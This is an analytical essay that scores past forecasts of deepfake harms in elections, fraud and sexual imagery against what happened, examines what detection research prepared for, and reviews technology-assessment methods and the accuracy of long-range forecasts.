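In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale who contributed to the 2018 survey, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Under the terms, which Political Wire quotes from *Wired*, the fake had to be a video, made with machine learning, of someone doing or saying something they had not, and it had to get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. Crootof stood to win a Manhattan cocktail. Her opponent was Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT and had earlier led Google's public policy on machine learning.

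No such video is on record, so Hwang won on the agreed terms. In December 2018, he wrote in Undark that deepfakes had not appeared in the American midterm elections. The closest case in The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem* was an anti-Trump video that a political group in Belgium made with ordinary effects software and published openly.

The terms of the bet were more specific than almost any warning of the previous thirty years. They specified the harm, the kind of victim, how the harm would occur, the date and the scale, but not who would be responsible. Because the terms used a count of views, the two sides also didn't have to argue about whether the video had changed any votes. But a single lost bet is only modest evidence. Suppose a neutral observer thought the chance of such a video in those months was either 50% or 10%, and considered both figures equally likely.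 Seeing no such video should raise her confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 64%.

Hwang's reasons are more informative than the result. He argued that propagandists want to spread as much falsehood as possible for as little money as possible, and that a relabelled photograph is enough. The White House had recently shared a sped-up clip that made a reporter appear to assault an intern. A deepfake took data, computing power and expertise, and gave the propagandist little in return. He also thought that news coverage had made the public wary. He therefore predicted that deepfakes would play no significant part in the 2020 elections either.

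### The June 2019 hearing and the 2020 election

Adam Schiff, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, held the first hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Surviving the first ‘deepfake’ election*, the hearing followed a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that someone had altered by simple means, which made it a "cheapfake" rather than a deepfake.

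*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collects predictions made at that hearing and elsewhere. Schiff described a "nightmarish" scenario and told social media companies to set their policies immediately rather than in 2021, after deepfakes had "polluted the 2020 elections". Citron, one of the law professors, said that deepfakes could tip an election. Senator Marco Rubio compared a realistic fake video to aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Meneses was looking for warnings about elections, so his list doesn't show what else the witnesses discussed. The security firm Nisos was in a clear minority when it wrote, a year before the vote, that it did not expect deepfakes to be widely used for disinformation that election season.

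Nisos was right. The best-known political deepfakes of the campaign were advertisements labeled as fake, in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that they were damaging their own democracy without foreign help. By the definition used here, Schiff's warning was a false alarm.

Meneses thinks the warnings prevented the harm. He points to the rules on manipulated media that Facebook and Twitter adopted in early 2020, California's ban on deceptive fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election, and a public that had learned to be suspicious. He also argues that deepfakes were still hard to make and that simpler lies worked, which explains more. Deepfakes were also absent from the 2018 midterms, before those rules and that law existed. California's law against pornographic deepfakes took effect at the same time as its election law, and nobody suggests that those videos stopped.

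Real videos mistaken for fakes caused more trouble. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after the government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had not been seen for months. The soldiers believed the video was fake, but Bongo later confirmed it was real. Henry Ajder, who co-wrote a 2019 report on deepfakes, told MIT Technology Review that the more tangible threat at the time was that people could use the idea of deepfakes to make real things appear fake.

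### Two assessments from 2020

In *Deepfakes*, a forecast written in May 2020 for a NATO research centre in Riga, Hwang (2020) reasoned that a detector needs many examples of the fakes it is supposed to catch. A popular app produces thousands, so researchers can soon train a good detector for it, but they have nothing to train on if a state builds its own program and holds back the results until a crucial moment. Hwang concluded that simple fakes such as face swaps would become less of a threat as they became more common, and that a few tailored fakes from well-funded campaigns were the greater danger. In a paper for Georgetown University that year, Hwang added that detection could keep the crude fakes "largely at bay".

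Hwang's argument tacitly assumes that somebody runs the detector on the picture and that the harm ends when people learn the picture is fake. These assumptions are reasonable for propaganda on a large platform, which was his subject, but they don't hold for a naked picture of a pupil in her classmates' group chat. Hwang also assumed that forgers could convincingly imitate only people who appear in a great deal of footage, such as politicians and film stars.

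Two months later, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020) described software that had already removed that limit. One program could animate a single photograph. A company selling a voice service claimed it could make a convincing copy of a voice from five minutes of speech and a passable one from one minute. Bateman worked for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that had gathered more than thirty experts from banks, technology firms and regulators that February.

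For each of ten scenarios, he took an existing crime, imagined how synthetic media might improve it, and asked whether criminals would bother. Six scenarios involved fakes for a mass audience, such as a false recording of a chief executive meant to move a share price. The other four involved what he called narrowcast fakes, which a criminal sends privately to a chosen victim. He noted that policymakers had given these little attention.

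He started from the British payment fraud of 2019 and expected a more ambitious thief to put a false face into a live video call, where poor picture quality would hide the flaws. He thought scams in a relative's voice would be very useful to skilled criminals but took research and labour, so indiscriminate scams would remain more common. He also predicted that someone could automate fake pornography and produce it "on a mass scale", since one social media picture per victim was enough. He described this as a tool for extortion but doubted that many criminals would switch to it, because their bluffs already paid well.

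### Elections from 2023 to 2026

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. The United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union all held elections that year. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any of them.

Most of the fakes that circulated were not the kind people had feared. In an analysis of 78 election deepfakes published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, half were not deceptive, and the makers of the rest could have got the same effect cheaply without AI. Tech Policy Press describes a similar result from a Purdue University database, in which many of the fakes were satire or flattered the candidate. In New Hampshire, phone calls using a synthetic Joe Biden voice told voters to stay at home. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes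 Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet*, the man behind the calls was a Democratic operative who supposedly wanted to raise awareness of the danger, and officials saw no effect on turnout.

Slovakia is the hardest case for the sceptics. A fake recording of Michal Šimečka, a leading candidate, spread days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, while the media were barred from reporting on the campaign. The Brennan Center, which mistakenly calls the election presidential, thinks the recording may have tipped it, but nobody has shown that it did. The recording closely matches the eve-of-election audio clip in Chesney and Citron's list. It would not have won Crootof her bet, because it was audio only, and two million views would have been hard to reach in a country of under six million people.

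Experiments support Hwang's view that video adds less than people assume. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with a professional actor and found that people believed them about as often as similar falsehoods in text or audio. But participants often mistook a real video for a fake when it showed a politician of their own party in a scandal. In 2024 some Republicans likewise claimed that a genuine phone call from Biden to Kamala Harris was AI-generated.

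By the 2026 midterms, deepfakes had become an ordinary campaign tool. The American Prospect (2026) describes a National Republican Senatorial Committee video in which a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, reads out his own old social media posts. A tiny label in the corner said that AI had generated it. None of the forecasters of 2018 to 2020 had expected a national party to release a deepfake under its own name, using words the victim had written.

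### Fraud

The forecasts about fraud were almost exactly right. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic, a method Bateman had described four years earlier. The loss was about a hundred times what thieves took in the 2019 British case. Raza reports that scams on families, such as an imitation of a grandchild's voice asking for money or a false kidnapping, are more common than attacks on companies.

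Complaints to the FBI that mention synthetic media have grown more than tenfold over the years for which Raza has figures. She also puts the reported losses in the billions of dollars, but that figure is much less reliable because the FBI counts many of these frauds as "business email compromise", along with ordinary hacked email accounts. Losses in that category had already reached $1.7 billion in 2019, when cloned voices were still a novelty. Raza therefore charts complaints rather than dollars.

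Scammers also use famous faces to steal from the public. On 18 June 2024, a synthetic Elon Musk on a YouTube livestream promised to double any cryptocurrency that viewers sent him. The scam took in more than $50,000 in two hours, according to DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024). The scientists Cook interviewed in 2002 had listed false endorsements by trusted figures among the likely abuses.

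### Sexual images and the European ban

In August 2024 it emerged that pupils across South Korea had been making sexual fakes of people they knew and sharing them on Telegram. Raza reports that more than 500 schools were affected, with thousands of victims, and that minors made up over 80% of the identified suspects. The number of victims is uncertain, because one of the two news reports she cites has a lower figure in its headline, an education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers for the year up to October. Either way, Jon Klein's 2017 prediction that teenagers would make fake videos of each other had come true.

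The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, assessed 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Raza gives a total of 8,029 when pictures are included. The small starting figure makes the rise of about 260-fold look more dramatic, and the count also depends on how much material the analysts review. But even if they had reviewed ten times as much material in 2025, the real increase would still be about 26-fold. The senators who backed the 1996 law had predicted this harm.

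The European Union's ban on nudify systems took effect on 2 December 2026, eight years after Chesney and Citron wrote about the high school girl. Because the ban applies to companies, it should work best against commercial apps and large chatbots. It will do less to stop people who run free software at home, as FakeApp users did.

American legislators have also changed their priorities since the 2019 hearing. NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared* reports that Congress has acted on sexual deepfakes but has not regulated synthetic media in campaigns.

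### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Which harm | Who to whom | Route | When | How likely or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Impersonation by voice: right | Not given | Speech synthesis: right | By 2023: right | Not given |
| Chesney and Citron, 2018, on sex | Sexual fakes of private people: right | Acquaintances, mostly to women: right | Faces from social media: right | Already under way: right | Not given |
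| Chesney and Citron, 2018, on elections | A fake tips an election: not shown | States or individuals, to candidates: right | Video or audio: right | "Sooner or later": too vague | "Bound to": too strong |
| Crootof, 2018 | A campaign in turmoil: wrong | Culprit not given, to a campaign | Machine-made video: wrong | By the end of 2018: wrong | Over two million views: wrong |
| Schiff, 2019 | A polluted election: wrong | Not given | Viral deepfakes: wrong | 2020: wrong | Not given |
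| Hwang, 2020 | A few tailored political fakes: not so far | States, to the public: not so far | Custom programs: not so far | "Over time": too vague | Popular fakes matter less: wrong |
| Bateman, 2020, on fraud | False payment orders: right | Criminals, to companies: right | Cloned voice and live video: right | Already possible: right | Not given |

Hwang's bets against election deepfakes in 2018 and 2020 were also correct, as was Nisos's prediction. Hwang anticipated what propagandists would do, but he was wrong about which fakes would matter because he judged popular fakes by how much they could mislead the public.

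In the rows on fraud and sexual fakes, the writers had an advantage because they started from crimes with known victims and asked how the new tool would help the criminal. For elections, Chesney and Citron could start only from a failed attack, in which Russians leaked stolen and partly altered documents in 2017 to keep Emmanuel Macron from becoming president of France. The two professors had to imagine the same operation with a deepfake.

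### What detection researchers prepared for

People who build deepfake detectors make a kind of forecast when they choose which fakes to prepare for. Shaina Raza, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, tried to measure those choices. She started with 13,159 records from a database of scholarly papers, removed those that were off-topic, rarely cited or in dubious journals, and set aside the papers from 2026, which left 3,124. She then kept the 438 that had appeared at major venues or were highly cited preprints.

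She sorted the papers by main target, using weighted keywords in their titles and abstracts. Forty-nine had no particular target, for example because they were surveys or dealt with watermarks. The other 389 divide as follows.

| Main target | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps and talking heads of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Synthetic or cloned voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Intimate images made by peers | 1 | 0.3% |
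| Fakes passed around in messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live fakes during a call | 0 | 0% |

Raza found that nearly all of the voice papers test recordings after the event, in the style of the ASVspoof challenges. That makes them less useful against telephone fraud than they appear, because a grandmother needs a warning within seconds, even on a poor line, if the caller is not her grandson.

The most important of Raza's three explanations is the appeal of benchmarks, which are shared collections of real and fake clips with an agreed way of scoring. A student who tests a new detector on a familiar benchmark can compare it with dozens of others, and reviewers know how to judge the result, whereas a student who collects scam calls has to justify everything from the beginning. Of the 13 widely cited benchmarks, ten contain faces or talking heads of public figures, three involve sound, and none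 covers intimate images or live calls. One of the earliest, FaceForensics++, came from a group that included Thies and Nießner, who had also worked on Face2Face.

Her next explanation is that researchers cannot obtain or share data on the worst harms. They may not pass on intimate pictures of real victims, cannot lawfully collect child abuse images at all, and have no access to recordings held by telephone companies and the police. Pictures of celebrities' faces, by contrast, are easy to get. Her last explanation is publicity. One fake of a head of state brings headlines, hearings and research money, while thousands of private victims appear once a year in a charity's statistics.

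She wants researchers to move towards detectors that work during a phone call and tools that let victims search for fakes without handing over their pictures. She also wants checks that run on the phone itself, because central detectors cannot scan encrypted messages.

Even the preparation for public figures was not very effective. The winning program in Facebook's 2020 detection contest missed more than a third of the fakes. Fortune (2020) reports that the leading entrants had not used the traces human experts look for, such as a file's metadata. Facebook said that either those traces don't help or machine learning specialists don't know about them.

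### How far Raza's count can be trusted

Raza counted detection papers, which are not predictions. A researcher who trains a detector on film stars may know that most victims are not famous. Two of her own explanations, benchmarks and data, concern what researchers could publish rather than what they expected. Her label for the largest group is overstated, since the group includes methods that would work on anyone's face, and Facebook's contest used clips of hired actors. She also wrongly describes Chesney and Citron's article as a set of scenarios about public figures, when it includes the ex-girlfriend and the high school girl. Her figures do show that naming a harm did not lead anyone to work on it.

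Sorting by keyword may also have excluded some papers on the neglected harms. To be counted, a paper had to contain one of a list of terms such as "deepfake" or "non-consensual intimate", and the list has neither "nudify" nor "child sexual abuse". Raza also admits that her terms found little at conferences on computer security and on how people use computers, where such work often appears, and that nobody checked the sorting by hand. Even a large error would leave a wide gap, though. If she missed 40 papers on intimate images, their share would rise from 0.3% to just under 10%, and the share on public figures would fall from 71% to 64%.

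Her comparison of harms is less even-handed. She counts complaints, videos and victims for fraud and intimate images, but for politics she asks whether a deepfake video demonstrably changed the result of an election, a test that hardly any single campaign event could meet. Because she considers only video, she also leaves out the Slovak recording and the Biden calls. She adds AI-made child abuse videos to the images made by peers, although nothing in the figures connects those videos with schoolchildren. A fairer test would make political fakes look more harmful than they do in her paper, but probably still less harmful than fraud and sexual images, since at least half of the 78 election fakes deceived nobody.

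The objection Raza takes most seriously is that the political disaster may still come. She accepts this, but replies that a possible future harm can't justify neglecting a present one. Another objection is that detectors deterred the forgers of 2024. She answers that journalists and ordinary users found most of the fakes, and that there is no record of a detector stopping one. Others would leave the problem to secure labels that prove where a picture came from. Raza says these labels help a newspaper but can't tell a mother whether the voice on the telephone is her daughter's.

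### Harms that people named early and gave little weight

Sexual fakes of private people are the clearest case of a predicted harm. Chesney and Citron described them with examples in 2018, and in 2020 Bateman foresaw that they could be made in bulk from one photograph of each victim. But he classed this as extortion in a report for banks, and of 389 papers by detection researchers, one was on the subject.

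Voice scams targeting families had a similar history. David Howard warned of them in 2007, Chesney and Citron later warned of fake kidnappings, and Bateman noted that hardly anyone was paying attention to fakes that reach victims privately. Raza still counted no papers on detecting a cloned voice during a call.

The liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake, also belongs here. Reporting on Ajder's work, *MIT Technology Review* observed that American companies and policymakers had focused almost exclusively on fakes that look real. A better detector does little for a politician's victim if half the public refuses to believe the victim's genuine recording.

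None of these forecasts estimated the size of the harms, though by 2019 there was a basis for doing so. A study that Bateman cites found that 96% of the deepfakes online were pornographic, while nobody could point to an election that a deepfake had changed. It was still sensible to worry about elections, because a rare disaster can matter more than many smaller injuries. But a ranking of the harms in 2019 by number of known victims would have correctly put sexual images first.

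## Technology assessment methods and the record of long-range forecasts

Most people who forecast the harms of deepfakes after 2017 worked alone or in small groups and chose for themselves which harms to examine. By then, governments and universities had spent decades on technology assessment, a set of more organised methods for studying a technology's likely effects on society early enough to inform decisions about it. Whether these methods could have improved the warnings of the 1990s depends on which questions researchers must answer when using them, and on how often forecasts of technology twenty or thirty years ahead have been correct.

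### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972, the US Congress passed a law creating its own office for such studies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Congress wanted early indications of the probable good and bad effects of technologies to consider when legislating. The OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

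A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began when the chairman and the leading minority member of a congressional committee asked for one. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* describes the next steps. Staff checked that they had the resources and that both parties had an interest in the subject. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, then decided whether to go ahead. For each major study, OTA recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts. The panel didn't have to agree, because OTA wanted a wide range of views and took responsibility for the conclusions itself. Staff and contractors did the research, outside experts reviewed it, and the board authorised the report's release. The process took one to two years.

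The Senate's work on computer-made images of children went ahead without a graphics researcher, a gap this procedure might have filled. An OTA panel would probably have included one, along with prosecutors and children's charities. But the new Republican majority withdrew OTA's funding, and it closed on 29 September 1995, the same month Senator Hatch introduced his bill.

### What OTA wrote about altered pictures

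OTA treated digital retouching as a copyright problem. *Impact of Technology on the Creative Environment*, a chapter of its 1986 report on intellectual property, shows a photograph of four hikers and a version in which copied patches of sky and mountain cover three of them. The staff cited the 1985 article by Brand and colleagues, which opens with the faked motel bedroom. But their discussion of retouching is about the photographer, who could lose control of his pictures and might no longer be able to trace their uses. It does not consider how someone could use an altered picture to harm the people in it.

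Much of this is explained by Congress having asked for a study of intellectual property. OTA invited photographers, musicians and software developers to its workshops, and they worried about other people taking their work. The chapter still came close to anticipating two later developments. It describes computer-drawn dancers that copied the steps of a real dancer on videotape, a technique distantly related to facial reenactment. It also predicts that expensive editing tools would become more accessible, and notes that musicians could already make tapes in their basements that sounded as good as a studio's.

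Two years later, OTA's *Science, Technology, and the First Amendment* (1988) covered distribution, the other half of the problem. The staff expected networks on which many people shared information with one another to partly replace publishing by one organisation for many readers. They warned that the operators of such networks might be unable to check everything users posted, and asked who would then be liable for defamation. They even described an impersonation on April Fools' Day 1984, when someone joined USENET, an early discussion network, under the name of the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko. But they used this example to show that foreign speakers could escape national control, and their chapter on editing news covers electronic publishing without mentioning altered photographs.

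Farid attributes the scale of deepfakes to easy-to-use tools and to networks that spread the results instantly. OTA's staff had described early forms of both by 1988, in a study of copyright and a study of press freedom. OTA does not seem to have studied how the two together would affect the people in the pictures. Such a study would have required a committee with a reason to request it, and the committees that dealt with sexual abuse only began to examine the role of computers in the 1990s.

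### Collingridge's control dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge doubted that better forecasts were the answer. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call the control dilemma. A new technology is still easy to change, but people don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. By the time people worried about it, car makers had designed their engines for leaded fuel.

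He thought that attempts to solve the dilemma by predicting social effects would usually fail, so he asked instead how to keep control possible for longer. He advised decision-makers to treat each decision about a technology as a probable mistake. They should prefer options whose errors they can discover quickly and correct easily, keep other options open, and favour arrangements that still work tolerably if the forecast is wrong. After deciding, they should keep looking for evidence of error.

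This advice fits parts of the synthetic media case well. A laboratory that shares its program with a few research groups can still share it more widely later, but it can't take back code it has posted. The call-back rule for large payments is the kind of arrangement he favoured. Looking for evidence of error would have meant asking every year or so whether anyone had complained, and Noelle Martin could have answered that from about 2013.

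If researchers strictly followed Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions, though, they would never publish anything, since no publication is reversible. He also assumed that a technology is easy to control early on. That was true of lead in petrol, where a few companies made the decisions, but many separate groups worked on face and voice synthesis, and none could have stopped the others.

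### Three methods for acting early

Later scholars accepted Collingridge's dilemma and tried to involve outsiders in developing a technology while it was still easy to change. Constructive technology assessment began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, and Johan Schot and Arie Rip set out its theory in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997). Its practitioners try to influence design directly, whereas OTA reported to legislators. They first study how a technology and the organisations around it have developed. Then they write a few scenarios of how developers, customers, regulators and critics might react to one another. They discuss these with representatives of each group at a workshop, hoping that the developers will change their plans.

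David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed anticipatory governance with colleagues who studied nanotechnology. It has three parts. Foresight means describing several plausible futures without claiming to know which will come. Engagement means discussing them with members of the public. Integration means having social scientists work alongside researchers in the laboratory. Guston's colleague Erik Fisher developed a routine for integration in which, when researchers face a decision, the visiting social scientist asks what they are deciding, what they are taking into account, what else they could do and what might result. A visitor could have asked Bregler's group these questions when it chose Kennedy's denials as a demonstration.

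The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey published his method, anticipatory technology ethics, in 2012. An analyst using it examines three levels: the technology in general, the products people might build with it, and the ways people might use those products. At each level, the analyst checks for possible conflicts with a list of values such as privacy, autonomy and fairness. The analyst then judges how serious the conflicts are and may suggest design changes, assign responsibility or propose rules. At the level of use, Brey asks about people who don't use the product but are affected by it. That question matters most for synthetic media, because the victims of sexual fakes are not users of the software.

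### A scenario exercise for June 2002

The MIT talking-face system is a good test of these methods because much of the relevant information was public by June 2002. Suppose a research funder had gathered a dozen people that month and given them only what anyone could read by the end of it. They would have had Cook's article and Ezzat's thesis, but not the MIT group's viewer tests, which came out in 2003.

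Assessors would begin by describing the program, which needed a few minutes of film of someone facing the camera, ran on an ordinary computer and changed only the mouth. Next they would list what people were already doing with fakes made by other means. Hobbyists put actresses' faces on naked bodies, and a Californian had done the same with the faces of girls he knew. Pentagon planners had discussed faking a compromising video of Saddam Hussein. Lawyers in two trials had suggested that real pictures might be fake. *The trustworthy digital camera*, a 1994 NASA paper on how to restore trust in photographs, had listed "articles of clothing removed, heads attached to other people's bodies" among existing kinds of manipulation. *Photographs that lie* had reported fears that television producers might simulate news events from old footage.

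The group would then pick the two uncertainties that seemed to matter most and combine them. One might be how much material a program would need of its target, and the other who could run the program. In 1999 Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter had published a method that built a 3D model of a face from a single photograph, so it was reasonable to expect that programs might one day need much less than film footage.

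| | Only specialists can run the program | Anyone can run the program |
|---|---|---|
| It needs minutes of good film | Governments put words into foreign leaders' mouths | Hobbyists fake presidents, newsreaders and film stars |
| It needs a few photographs | Blackmailers hire an expert to fake a chosen victim | People fake former partners, classmates and colleagues |

Someone with the list of existing fakes would almost certainly have thought of sex when filling in the last square. The group would finish by naming signs that the world was moving towards that square, such as a program that works from photographs, a free version for beginners, private people who publish many pictures of themselves, and a first complaint from a private victim. Three of these four signs had appeared by about 2013. Blanz and colleagues swapped faces in photographs in 2004, Bitouk and colleagues could collect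 33,000 faces from websites by 2008, and Martin found the fakes of herself around 2013. The free version for beginners, FakeApp, came in 2018.

The exercise benefits from hindsight, because everyone now knows which two uncertainties mattered. A group in 2002 could just as easily have chosen how realistic the fakes would become and whether broadcasters would check them, since Cook's interviewees talked mainly about television and public trust. That would have produced four scenarios about false news and none about the classmate. A partial remedy is to run the exercise with several pairs of uncertainties and to start from existing abuses, as Bateman later did with financial crime.

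With the same evidence, the methods would have answered different questions.

| Method | Which harm | Who to whom | Route | When | How likely or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA-style study | Probably, from police and prosecutors | Probably | In outline | A condition, such as price | Rough count of existing fakes |
| Constructive technology assessment | Probably | Only if likely victims attend | In outline | No | No |
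| Anticipatory governance | Probably | Yes, if it includes the public | In outline, from the laboratory | No | No |
| Brey's ethics | Yes | Yes, in general terms | In outline | Only from someone else's forecast | No |

None of these methods could have described the exact technique, because nobody in 2002 had the combination of one encoder and two decoders that the Reddit user's software relied on. But "a program that learns a face from pictures" would have been precise enough for a legislator. The empty answers on the right are a more serious problem. A funder who learned that people would someday make fakes of their classmates, but not when or how many, would not have known how much money to set aside. Only the OTA-style study, with contractors and one to two years to work, had the means to count the fakes already in circulation.

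### How often long-range forecasts come true

A famous list of predictions comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated each prediction from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a prediction passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

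About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts from 1967 were judged correct. The best included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser considers grossly overconfident. He adds that nobody asked other experts the same questions in 1967, so it is hard to know how obvious the successes were.

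Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. They counted a forecast that named a year as a success only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that year. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer-range ones 14%. Of the nine features they examined, only the forecast's time horizon and method made a significant difference. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

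The dated warnings about synthetic media differ on this point. Wedding, Rawlins and Crootof all expected their events too early, and nobody who warned about faces or voices named a date that proved too late. People probably publish warnings because they think the danger is near, so anyone who expected deepfakes in thirty years had little reason to publish one.

The most encouraging result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of ground warfare in about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged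 0.65.

Kott and Perconti's test was much easier than the one Fye and colleagues used. If a 1996 forecast said a technology would exist by 2020, Fye and colleagues would require it to arrive within about seven years of 2020, while Kott and Perconti would also count it if it had arrived in 2001. Kott and Perconti also removed forecasts that were too vague to judge and turned "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, which may have made the forecasters look better or worse. Their list includes opposing forecasts, such as one source expecting powerful lasers on aircraft and another expecting none, so at least one of the two was bound to be right. The 0.76 figure therefore rests on forecasts selected by two senior officials of the Army's research laboratory.

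Kott and Perconti also report a study of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981. The study checked them in 2011 and found that 13 were right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

More recently, the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists. Ray Kurzweil, who extends past trends of exponential growth, scored 7%. The futurists who did better had studied their subjects in detail.

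| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 to 2000 | Judges' average rating of 2 or better | About 45%; about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts that named a year | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years; 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 1990s to 2020 | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

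On these figures, a person who predicted in 1997 that computers would make convincing faces and voices by 2020 was working in the easiest field for long-range forecasts. Albright suggested that forecasts in this field did well because computing power grew steadily and its cost fell, and those trends also drove the progress of synthetic media. Kurzweil went wrong by extending the same trends to many other things. The exact year in which synthetic media would become convincing was harder to predict. Howard forecast in 2007 that a computer could speak in anybody's voice within 10 to 15 years. That forecast would have passed the test of Fye and colleagues, but most forecasts made that far ahead fail it.

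### Effects are harder to predict than inventions

Nearly all these studies examine whether a technology arrived. There is much less evidence on whether people correctly predicted what others would do with it, which is more useful for understanding abuse. The best evidence is in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than those about the technologies themselves.

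Demand is one reason for the difference. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) reviewed the Hudson Institute's forecasts and noted that automated grocery stores were technically possible by then but shoppers didn't want them. By contrast, makers of sexual face swaps wanted them long before a program could do the work, and the researchers who built face-swapping programs had other customers in mind.

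Kott and Perconti left out forecasts about how armies would fight because these were outside their scope. They also admit that they did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, though they call such omissions just as serious as wrong predictions. Under their rules, forecasts of synthetic media would score well, since Rawlins, Haseltine and Howard all foresaw roughly what computers would produce. The score would not reflect that most of the specialists who spoke to reporters did not mention sexual abuse.

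Wise also found that specialists predicted the future of their field no better than other people did. That weakens the case for having a graphics researcher forecast dates for the Senate in 1996, though the researcher could still have described what the software of the day couldn't do. The finding doesn't contradict Luu, since a person without credentials can study a subject thoroughly and an expert can answer a reporter without thinking carefully.

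The National Academies argued in 2010 that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, since nobody can know whether it is accurate when it is made. This holds for forecasts that lead people to take precautions. Zelenskyy's warning would have been useful even if Russia had then dropped its plan. But if forecasters accept this argument, they never have to check their results, and unless someone does, funders will go on paying for methods that don't work.

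### An assessment made after the fact

In July 2021 the European Parliament published *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, a study by Mariëtte van Huijstee and colleagues for its technology assessment panel. Van Huijstee worked at the Rathenau Institute, which the Dutch government founded in 1986 to do technology assessment. The harms were already known by 2021. The researchers described psychological, financial and social damage and noted that women were the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

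The study then sorted the possible responses by where the law could act: the technology, the person who makes a deepfake, the platforms that circulate it, the person it shows and the audience. A legislator could use this as a checklist, which most of the warnings did not offer. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act three months earlier, but for deepfakes the draft mainly required labels, which do little for the victims of sexual fakes. The study's options included clearer rules on which uses of AI to prohibit, duties for companies that supply deepfake software, and organised support for victims.

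The European Union banned nudify systems five years later, after the scandal over Grok. The study had identified the harm, the victims and the route, and the institution that writes the law had received it while the Act was still a draft, but the ban came by amendment two years after the Act entered into force.

### The case that foresight changes little

Critics of foresight exercises can point to that delay. If a well-informed study of an existing harm had so little visible effect, a 2002 workshop on a harm nobody had yet suffered would probably have had less. The funder would have filed the report, and the MIT group would still have presented its work at SIGGRAPH a few weeks later. Workshops also produce many scenarios, and an unranked list of forty possible abuses doesn't help a busy official decide which to address.

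The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a different objection in *If and Then* (2007), an article on the ethics of nanotechnology. He argued that writers begin with "if this becomes possible" and soon discuss the consequences as though they were certain, which draws attention away from problems people already have. After 2018, for example, election deepfakes received attention at the expense of sexual deepfakes.

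Nordmann's point applies mainly to scenarios that start from the most dramatic thing a technology might do. An exercise that started from existing victims, as in the 2002 example, would have drawn attention to the hand-made fakes of the time, which police and websites could have dealt with at once.

The charge that nobody acts on the results is harder to answer. In the cases where people did act, they had a direct stake in the problem and could respond to it themselves. Speaker-verification researchers built countermeasures because fake voices raised the error rate of their own systems. Reddit closed its deepfakes forum when the press was writing about Reddit. In 2022 the Ukrainian government forecast a fake surrender and could warn the public itself, so nobody had to persuade it to act.

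## How AI researchers try to anticipate misuse now

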